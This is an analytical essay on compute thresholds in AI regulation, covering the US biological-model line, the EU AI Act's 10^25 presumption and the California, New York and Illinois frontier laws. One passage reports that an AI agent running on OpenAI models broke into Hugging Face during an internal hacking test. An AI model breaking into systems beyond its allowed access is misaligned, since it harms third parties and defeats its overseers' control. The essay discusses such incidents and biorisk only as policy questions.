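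Data seem to matter more than compute for progress in biological models. The biotechnology company Profluent says it has found scaling laws for protein models, but Fortune (2025) reports that these laws mostly concern training data. Epoch AI's 2026 report on 1,196 biological models likewise concludes that progress seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for abilities related to misuse.

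The data most relevant to a hazard can be a very small part of the total, which is a serious problem for a compute threshold meant to track that hazard. In UniProtKB, a large protein database, only about 2% of entries come from viruses, and only some of those viruses are known pathogens. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that biological tools have limited potential for harm if they lack data about harmful agents. Training compute is proportional to the number of tokens. If viral sequences made up 2% of the tokens, removing them would reduce the operation count by only 2%, but might remove much of the model's knowledge of viruses. The developers of Evo 2 and of the open-weight version of ESM3 excluded certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences, yet Evo 2's training compute was still far above 10^23 operations. Exclusion is also not a complete safeguard, since anyone with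 the weights can fine-tune the model on the missing sequences.

### Small tools and mixed data

Many specialised tools are far below the threshold. Moulange and colleagues calculate that RoseTTAFold, which has 130 million parameters, took at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations to train, using eight graphics processors for four weeks. That is about 1/270 of the threshold, and the computing would have cost about $10,000 in 2023. They conclude that compute controls are impractical for most biological design tools.

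A regulator could lower the line to cover such tools, but it would then have to deal with a very different set of developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general models, which means many more groups could build them. Universities produced the vast majority of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 database. Moulange and colleagues point out that regulators would find it harder to track so many developers or agree on standards with them, and that work could move to countries with looser rules. The 10^23 threshold covered few laboratories and missed most tools, and lowering it to 10^20 would have covered far more of both, including a great deal of ordinary academic research.

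Even the 10^23 line would not have remained a concern only for large companies, because a well-funded university group could afford that much compute. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, which assumes a low rental price, implies about $70,000 for 10^23. Epoch AI's 2026 figure, in the high millions of dollars for 10^24 operations, implies several hundred thousand dollars for 10^23.

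The word "primarily" left another gap. Galactica, a language model with 120 billion parameters, took more than 10^23 operations to train, and its data included protein and genetic databases. Because most of its training data were text, Epoch's survey concludes that it probably did not come under the biological threshold. The survey also shows how much biology a model could learn without being covered. There were about seven billion known protein sequences. At an average of 200 amino acids each, and one token per amino acid, they come to:

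7 × 10^9 × 200 = 1.4 × 10^12 tokens

A general model trained with 10^25 operations might learn from ten trillion tokens. Those tokens could include every known protein sequence and still be only 14% biological. The model's training compute would be 100 times the biological threshold, but its developer would not have to report it under either that threshold or the general one.

Developers mix data for good reasons, such as letting scientists describe the protein they want in plain language, but they could also do it to avoid reporting. If "primarily" means more than half of the tokens, the developers of a model like xTrimoPGLM-100B could avoid the threshold by adding slightly more than a trillion tokens of text. This would roughly double the training compute, so evasion would be expensive but feasible. The order doesn't specify whether to measure the share by tokens, operations or something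 else.

The threshold also depended on the use of biological sequence data, which doesn't match the hazard exactly. MegaSyn, the drug-discovery program that produced candidate nerve agents, designs small molecules, which are not biological sequences. Small-molecule design is one of the two largest categories in Epoch AI's 2026 database. Developers would have had to report such a tool only if it passed the general line of 10^26, even though the order's definition of a dangerous model covers chemical weapons as well as biological ones.

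### What a cheap duty to report can tolerate

Defenders of the line can reply that the order only required reports. Heim and Koessler's principle is that a crude measure should carry light duties. By that standard, a threshold that covers some harmless models may be acceptable if reporting takes little effort and helps the government decide which models to examine. The government also had much to learn about biological models. Villalobos and Atanasov expanded Epoch AI's dataset to more than 360 of these models in 2025 and found that fewer than 3% had any safeguards against misuse. In the larger 2026 database, only 2.5% of models had a documented risk assessment.

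This is a good defence against the complaint that the line covered harmless models. It is less convincing on the burden of reporting, because developers of biological models are often small. The Commerce Department estimated that its proposed general rule would take each of 15 companies about 330 hours a year. If a biological survey took as long, it would occupy one person for about eight weeks, which is a negligible burden for a large technology company but a heavy one for a university laboratory.

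The defence also doesn't apply to models that the threshold missed. A regulator can discard an unnecessary report about a protein model but can't follow up on a report that a smaller tool's developer never had to file. A notice requirement with little burden would have given the government early information about large sequence models, which is useful if scale turns out to matter, but not a reliable list of dangerous biological tools.

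### Biological risk from general models

General-purpose models may also help people make biological weapons. A protein model can propose a sequence, but its user needs the expertise to choose a target, make the molecule and test it. A general model can explain published research and help find out why an experiment failed. Moulange and colleagues cite a suggestion that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to weaponise anthrax, might have succeeded if its scientists could have consulted a language model about their laboratory work. This is speculation, but the order's definition likewise begins with models that make it substantially easier for "non-experts" to obtain such weapons. The biological threshold instead covered models mostly useful to experts.

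In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a general system that can browse the web and run software for its user, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Under OpenAI's safety framework, that level means a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this. The classification is weak evidence of actual danger, but it shows that OpenAI could no longer confidently rule the danger out. The 10^23 line would not have covered such a system, however skilled it was in biology, because general systems don't learn primarily from biological sequences.

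General and specialised models can also work together. Epoch AI's 2026 database includes research agents that can operate biological design tools, and NTI reports that some companies' policies are slowing public access to such language-model agents. An agent could let a novice use a small protein tool that previously required expertise. Neither model's training compute would show what the two could do together, and the protein tool might be far below any practical threshold.

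A mandate limited to biological weapons therefore can't be limited to biological models. To find dangerous general models early, the regulator also has to examine the leading ones before it knows which of them can help with a weapon. Developers already do something similar voluntarily. Epoch AI found that pre-release assessments and tests for dangerous biological abilities had become standard for frontier language models, such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. A law that required this would cover every frontier developer, even if the tests concerned only biology and developers had no further duties for models that passed.

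Some measures avoid this by regulating a later step. Moulange and colleagues favour measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and securing laboratory equipment. A DNA supplier can check a suspicious order no matter whether the sequence came from a model trained with 10^20 operations, a frontier system or a human scientist. Design tools may help people evade screening, but it targets biological weapons more directly than any compute threshold does.

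### What remains of the line in 2026

The biological threshold lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It had never been written into a permanent rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security had left these models out of its 2024 proposed rule, and its January 2025 export control used only the general threshold. No US federal rule in force in 2026 appears to contain a separate compute threshold for biological models, although the Bureau can also collect such reports through a mandatory survey without publishing a rule.

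The European Commission's own 10^23 figure helps to identify general-purpose models, so it does not fill the gap for biological models. A model that only designs proteins would normally not qualify as general-purpose, even at ten times that amount of compute.

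## The 10^25 presumption in the EU AI Act

The US federal thresholds lapsed in 2025, but the European Union's remains in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the duties attached to the threshold. The AI Act also explains more fully than Executive Order 14110 did what its threshold is meant to indicate. It classifies a model in several steps, only one of which depends on training compute.

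### How the Act classifies a model

To be classified as general-purpose under Article 3(63), an AI model must be able to handle a wide range of tasks and become part of many other systems or applications. A company that places such a model on the market, called a provider, must write technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

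The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a rough threshold of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models. They link this figure to models with about a billion parameters and a large training set, according to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. By the formula for dense transformers, a model of that size would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A developer can't avoid the rules by shrinking a model, because a smaller variant still counts as general-purpose if the larger model it is based on did, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

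Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced general-purpose models, so the required level of ability is not fixed. A model that meets the definition one year can fail it the next, without changing, because competitors have released better models.

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities and significantly affects the Union market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. In 2024 the European Commission gave examples, including easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation. Under *Article 51*, however, a general-purpose model only needs high-impact capabilities to be classified as having systemic risk, or a decision by the Commission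 that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The 10^25 presumption in Article 51(2) is only that a model has high-impact capabilities. It shifts the burden of proof, so the Commission doesn't have to test the model and the provider has to explain why the presumption is wrong. If the provider fails to notify the Commission within two weeks, as Article 52 requires, the Commission can designate the model once it learns of it.

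The provider can contest the classification in its notification by showing that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it presents no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. Since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, the most natural argument is that the model is well behind the leading ones. The developer of a leading model can hardly argue this, even if its tests found that the model gives no useful help with weapons or hacking. The exemption therefore seems to depend more on how capable a model is relative to others than on whether anyone has shown it to be dangerous.

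It is also hard to use before training, when there is no model to test. Erben and colleagues suggest in their study for the Joint Research Centre that a developer could compare its planned model with similar existing ones at that stage.

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties are much heavier than the reports required by the US order. Open-weight developers can skip some of the ordinary documentation unless their model has systemic risk.

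In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that describes how to meet these duties. It singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. As with the US order, particular dangers determine much of what a company has to examine but have little influence on which companies are covered.

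### A relative definition and a fixed number

Erben and colleagues think lawmakers probably chose 10^25 to capture models that matched the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. If so, the number and the definition covered roughly the same models in 2023, but they no longer do. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that growth continued, the threshold would have to be 64 to 125 times higher by the end of 2026, between 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27 operations, to keep its end-of-2023 position relative to the frontier.

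A new model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would be far below that range. It might be useful and popular without coming close to the most advanced models, so it would not meet the definition of high-impact capabilities in Article 3(64). The law would still presume that it did, and its provider would have a frontier developer's duties unless the Commission accepted the provider's objections. As more mid-range developers pass 10^25, the presumption covers more models below the frontier.

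The threshold has much less effect on the frontier itself. Article 51(1) covers any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, which can be established through benchmarks and other technical evidence as well as through the presumption. A model that matched the best ones using 8 × 10^24 operations would meet the definition, although someone would have to demonstrate this. Raising the threshold to 10^26 or 10^27 would likewise leave the most advanced models legally covered. The presumption would no longer apply to weaker models below the new threshold, and the Commission would have more to prove about any frontier model below it.

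CERRE criticises the use of a single number as a significant shift away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technical method over another. Erben and colleagues expect compute thresholds to push developers towards methods that use less compute, and to discourage research into methods that need a lot of compute now but might prove valuable. They give the example of merging two separately trained models. The compute used to train each could be added together, so the merged model might cross the threshold without being much better than either original.

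### What goes into the total

The Act's "cumulative" total includes compute used for post-training and for generating synthetic data, because Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, counts activities and methods intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. The compute used to generate synthetic data can be enough on its own to put a developer's model above the 10^25 threshold.

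Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, partly on five trillion tokens of text that it generated with an existing model of 400 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter:

C_synthetic ≈ 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is 1.2 × 10^25 with the synthetic data included, which is above the threshold, and 20% below the threshold without them. Erben and colleagues would prefer to leave out synthetic data that other developers could reuse, because such data resemble an ordinary dataset and an auditor would struggle to tell which model had produced them. They acknowledge that Recital 111 supports including them.

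Their own test counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. They apply the test to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for one good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training steps would have missed more than 99% of the operations. AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model, but developers have begun to train language models in similar ways.

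Training compute is harder to count for combined models. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 operations to train, the total could be 10^26, or 10^25 if only the largest component counts. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest, arguing that combining models mostly reuses existing abilities. They concede that a developer could then hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

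They also propose that developers estimate total compute from both hardware use and model size, then report the geometric mean. In the models they checked, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Developers could omit minor operations from their detailed records if these together made up less than 20% of the total. An error of that size matters little for a model at 10^26, but it can change the classification of one at 9 × 10^24. Models close to the threshold are the least likely to be at the frontier.

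### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Many companies adapt existing models instead of training their own. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model may itself become a provider, particularly if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original (CADE, *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #27*).

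Consider a firm that adapts Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model that took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so that it answers questions about French law. The firm trains it on two billion tokens of statutes and judgments:

C_modification ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^9) ≈ 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP

C_limit ≈ (3.8 × 10^25) / 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The modification is about 2,600 times too small to make the firm a provider. When a firm retrains all of a model's parameters in the ordinary way, the parameter count cancels out, and the threshold is a third of the tokens the original developer used, which for this model is more than five trillion. A firm that did that much training would use over 10^25 operations on the modification alone and would take on the duties for models with systemic risk.

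Reinforcement learning could bring more modifiers close to the one-third limit. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, or about a quarter of the compute used before that stage. Another company doing the same post-training on DeepSeek's base model would therefore still have been below the limit.

Developers of closed models often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the European Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

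The one-third rule does not fit easily with a cumulative threshold. If a company adds 2 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25, but the addition is only 22% of the original compute. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the Commission when the combined total is reasonably certain to exceed the threshold. Under the one-third rule, however, the company that pushed the total past the threshold would not normally be a provider.

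The rule spares thousands of small firms from duties they could not meet, which is a good reason to have it. But it measures a modification only by the compute used, and someone could remove a model's safeguards, or train it on data about dangerous viruses, with far less than a third of the original compute. Another study in the Joint Research Centre's collection proposes judging modified models by changes in their behaviour, which would test more directly for danger.

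### Designation and the number of users

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and autonomy, and the numbers of business users and end-users. The annex gives biological sequences as an example of an input or output, but the Commission cannot designate specialised protein and DNA models, because its power covers only general-purpose models.

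None of these criteria is a specific danger, though some, such as autonomy, are closer to one than training compute is. Reach differs most from compute. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The Commission said in 2024 that some models below the state of the art might pose systemic risks because of their reach or the tools built around them.

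Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, worked out how the Commission could apply this criterion. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing a question into a chatbot. They exclude people who only read an article that the chatbot wrote, because counting them would put almost every internet user within reach of every major model.

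Röttger and colleagues are concerned about bias. A chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation, or that writes stories full of gender stereotypes, may influence each user only slightly, but the effects could add up across millions of people, even if the model is not at the frontier. They consider these harms less severe than those that very capable models might cause, and accept that reach alone would not plausibly lead to a catastrophe. But they think the harms are almost certainly occurring already, through ordinary use.

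Under their proposal, companies that offer models to many users would report monthly user numbers for each model. Both the operator of a chatbot and the company supplying the underlying model would report, because one business customer can serve thousands of people. They expect hundreds of companies to report, and suggest considering reach only for models with millions of users. A model that lost users could fall back below the trigger, which can't happen with a compute threshold because a model's total training compute never goes down.

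Using reach alone is legally difficult because Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which a popular but mediocre model lacks. Röttger and colleagues rely on Recital 111, which treats high-impact capabilities and a significant market impact due to reach as alternatives, and they recommend reach as one criterion among several. They also warn that a criterion based only on reach would extend the duties to more companies and might draw attention away from frontier dangers. Such a criterion would not make the regime better at addressing weapons or cyberattacks.

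The Commission has so far put little effort into designation. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document placed the criteria for designating models with systemic risk among the less urgent items. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities and says it was unclear whether the less urgent items would have to wait until after 2026. Until the Commission develops the other criteria, the 10^25 presumption will probably decide most cases.

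### The power to change the number

The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) requires it to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to change the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. The Commission judges when a change is necessary, and the Act sets no deadline or formula. The European Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to a delegated act.

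The aim of reflecting the state of the art fits a relative threshold better than one tied to a constant level of danger. Article 51(3) mentions algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as developments that might require a change. Better algorithms are usually a reason to lower a threshold, but they are a weaker reason here because the threshold is meant to track the ability of the leading model at the time. If all developers have the same methods, matching the leader takes as much compute as the leader used, however good those methods are. Lowering the threshold makes sense mainly if some developers can match the leader with much less compute.

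Heim and Koessler's criticism of the Act's reference to hardware is sound if the threshold is meant to track danger. The reference is easier to defend if the threshold is meant to track the frontier, because more efficient hardware lets leading developers train larger models, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the Commission raise the threshold to 10^26. They argued that 10^25 would cover too many models, including earlier generations that probably posed no systemic risk, and would leave the regulator with more models than it could examine well. According to some projections, hundreds of models would pass 10^25 by 2026. If frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, raising the threshold tenfold would offset only about 17 to 20 months of growth, so they also proposed a review every six months.

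Erben and colleagues also considered an automatic rule, such as a threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. It would keep pace with growing training runs without any decision by officials, but it would make planning difficult for smaller developers, because a competitor's announcement could change their legal duties. A leading company could also influence the threshold by publishing or withholding its figures. They tentatively prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, with published forecasts of how the threshold is likely to change.

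When abilities first seen at the frontier become available at lower compute, they advise the regulator to respond with other measures and lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower number would bring in many older models. This advice follows from their aim of finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models. As a dangerous ability spread to models trained with less compute, the presumption would not cover those models, even though more people could use the ability. The Commission could still designate them, but only one by one.

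Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and other experts supported revising the threshold, together with a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law.

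It had still not committed itself by April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. He described a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. Companies that plan training runs months ahead benefit from a fixed threshold. But firms below the frontier are the most likely to gain from a higher one, since the leaders would meet the definition anyway.

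In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), a general reform intended to simplify the Act, but left the threshold unchanged. Article 51(2) still sets it at 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July, which the Commission's AI Act Service Desk was still displaying in late November. By then, training compute had grown for three years, and the Commission's own outside experts had recommended raising the threshold.

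### What enforcement shows about coverage

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period, which the Act as adopted set to end in August 2027. For example, Llama 3.1 405B is well above the threshold, but Meta's duties for it take effect later because it was released in 2024.

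The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to companies that included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

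Other accounts differ on which providers received which questions. Arab 48 reports in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests went to such providers, and that those whose models have systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

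The difference affects how far the 10^25 presumption appears to reach. If more than 30 companies had to answer questions about Article 55, its duties already extend well beyond the few developers at the frontier. On Mondaq's account, the figure shows only that many companies make general-purpose models, for which the rough line is 10^23. Mätzler's version is compatible with many companies receiving requests and far fewer having models with systemic risk. The Commission has not named the recipients, so the requests don't establish how many companies have models above the 10^25 threshold. The requests are also not findings that anyone broke the law.

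Signatures to the Code of Practice are no better as a measure, because the code is voluntary and companies can comply in other ways. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, while Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta's duties under the Act are the same as if it had signed.

The Commission could narrow the regime in practice by choosing whom to investigate. Soares quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for firm enforcement, who wants regulators to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That would focus most of the scrutiny on frontier developers, much as a higher threshold would. A mid-range developer above 10^25 would still have to carry out the evaluations and security work, and could not be sure that the Commission would continue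 to leave it alone.

### Models that stay inside the company

The AI Act regulates models that reach the European market, so it may not cover even the largest training runs if developers keep the resulting models to themselves. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 also apply only to providers, and a company does not become a model's provider if it never markets the model. Under Recital 97, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

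A company could train a model with 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold, and use it only to help its own staff with AI research. If it never intended to sell the model or offer it to customers, it would have a good argument that it need not notify the Commission, test the model or protect it against theft. The model could still be dangerous, because thieves could steal it or it could take harmful actions on the internet while working for the company's researchers.

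This argument has limits. If the internal model were essential to a service sold in Europe, Recital 97 would not exempt it. A model that writes much of the code for a public chatbot might count as essential, though a company could reply that its engineers would have managed without it. The exclusion is also less useful for a model that the company plans to release later, because the Commission expects companies to notify it of large training runs for models intended for the market. Article 55 requires providers to consider risks from a model's development as well as its use. Arab 48 reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

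In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal OpenAI test of its agents' hacking skills. Soares describes the incident as an example of the systemic risk that the AI Act was meant to address. If a similar attack came from a model that its developer never meant to release, the Commission would have a weak legal basis for applying Article 55, however much compute was used to train the model.

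## State laws and South Korea: a compute line joined to a second test

After President Trump revoked the federal reporting duty in January 2025, California, New York and Illinois wrote its threshold of 10^26 operations into law, and South Korea adopted it too. Each also applies a second test, at least for its heaviest duties. The American states use financial tests, which exempt small developers rather than harmless models. A test that exempted models that give no help with weapons, for example, could tie the threshold more closely to danger.

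### SB 1047 and the price of a training run

California tried first, in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener to prevent "critical harms", meaning certain kinds of mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the attorney general could have sought damages if they failed. These duties were much heavier than the reports the federal order required.

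In an early version, more than 10^26 operations were enough to bring a model under the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. Critics objected that falling prices would bring in far more than frontier models, and a later amendment added a minimum cost. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* defines a covered model as one trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have calculated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing, so a company that got its chips cheaply could not have escaped. The two conditions together give:

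SB 1047 line = the larger of 10^26 and C_100

C_100 is the amount of training compute that $100 million buys. Heim and Koessler used a low rental price to estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, which put C_100 at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If hardware prices had kept falling at their past rate, C_100 would have risen by about 40% a year without official action. But the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so the cost test would have kept covering every leading developer and mainly exempted those further behind.

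CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* counts the exemption for small developers as an advantage of compute thresholds, but that exemption normally lasts only as long as computing stays expensive. SB 1047 would have made it permanent, because a state agency could update the number of operations after 2027 but not the dollar amounts, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. If better algorithms had let someone train a dangerous model for $20 million, the agency could have cut the compute threshold a hundredfold and the law still would not have covered the model.

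### Newsom's veto and the replies

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. He warned that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them (quoted in The Decoder, *Newsom rejects California’s AI bill, says it gives false sense of security*).

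Newsom had good grounds for calling size a poor guide to danger. RoseTTAFold, the protein-structure tool discussed earlier, was trained with about 270,000 times less compute than SB 1047's threshold. But if a law doesn't cover dangerous small models, that is a reason to add a rule for them, not to exempt large ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, doubted that the objection was sincere, arguing that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that covered smaller models. That is a guess about his motives, though the law he signed a year later doesn't cover small models either.

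The complaint about basic functions is weaker for general models. One customer may use a model to summarise e-mails while another asks it for help breaking into a bank, and the developer has to decide how to train and test the model before knowing about either use.

Wiener replied that AI companies now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reports. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* had stressed that the bill applied to an extremely small set of developers, many of which already took similar precautions voluntarily. That is a fair answer to worries about the burden on start-ups, but it doesn't show that the bill covered the right models.

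### What SB 53 kept and changed

Exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a frontier model under the law is one designed for generality of output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations. The definition has no test of danger. It also has no minimum cost, which makes it broader than SB 1047's in that respect.

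Danger matters to the developer's duties but not to whether a model counts as a frontier model. The central term in the duties is "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident involving a frontier model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the conduct that counts: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, specified crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evasion of the developer's or user's control.

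The heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a frontier model and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company must write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law centres on disclosure, whereas SB 1047 centred on a duty of reasonable care enforced through damages. California thus moved closer to Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude measure should carry light duties, because it lightened the duties but kept the measure that Newsom had criticised.

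SB 53 counts all the compute in the original training run and in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Under SB 1047, a fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. SB 53 has no such minimum. Suppose a small firm spends 10^22 operations adapting an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. The total is above the threshold, although the firm contributed only one part in 20,000 of the compute. On a literal reading, the firm might have trained a frontier model, though a court could decide that so small a change is not a material modification. The revenue test would at least exempt the firm from the heavier duties.

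SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the law's definitions so that they still describe models and developers at the frontier. Only the legislature can change the 10^26 threshold. Because the review is meant to follow the frontier, it is more likely to lead to a higher threshold than a lower one.

### New York and Illinois

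New York first took a different approach in its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a definition much like SB 1047's, with 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. The definition also covered models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer trains a smaller model on a frontier model or its output, if the smaller model's own compute cost more than $5 million.

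At Heim and Koessler's rental price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so this clause could cover models trained with less than a tenth of the compute in the general threshold. It sensibly covered cheap models likely to have inherited a frontier model's abilities, and perhaps its dangers. But it applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total, so a small company that distilled a rival's model would have been exempt, even if a large company would have been covered for producing the same model.

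Hochul signed an amendment to the law in March 2026, before it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amendment replaced the compute-spending test for large developers with a revenue test, set at $500 million as in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a frontier model is now a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A distilled model therefore counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds that number.

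After the amendment, the law covers fewer cheap distilled models and more large training runs by firms with little revenue. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

Illinois adopted the same two tiers in 2026 in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act keeps the threshold the same but again adds duties, mainly a yearly audit of large frontier developers by an independent third party. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure and whistleblower provisions start in January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start in January 2028.

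The three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which means practically every major frontier developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Illinois also requires large developers' frameworks to address risks from the internal use of frontier models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. A large developer that already sells one model in the state would therefore have to address the risks of a more capable one that it keeps for its own researchers. The EU's rules depend on placing a model on the market, so they are much less clear about models used only internally.

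### Whether the revenue test narrows or widens the law

In all three states, a company's revenue matters only if it trains a frontier model. A bank with $50 billion in revenue and no such model has no duties, nor does a large software company that trains only small models. The revenue test therefore narrows the set of companies with the heavier duties. The required frameworks and reports concern only frontier models, and a large developer's model trained with 10^25 operations falls outside that definition.

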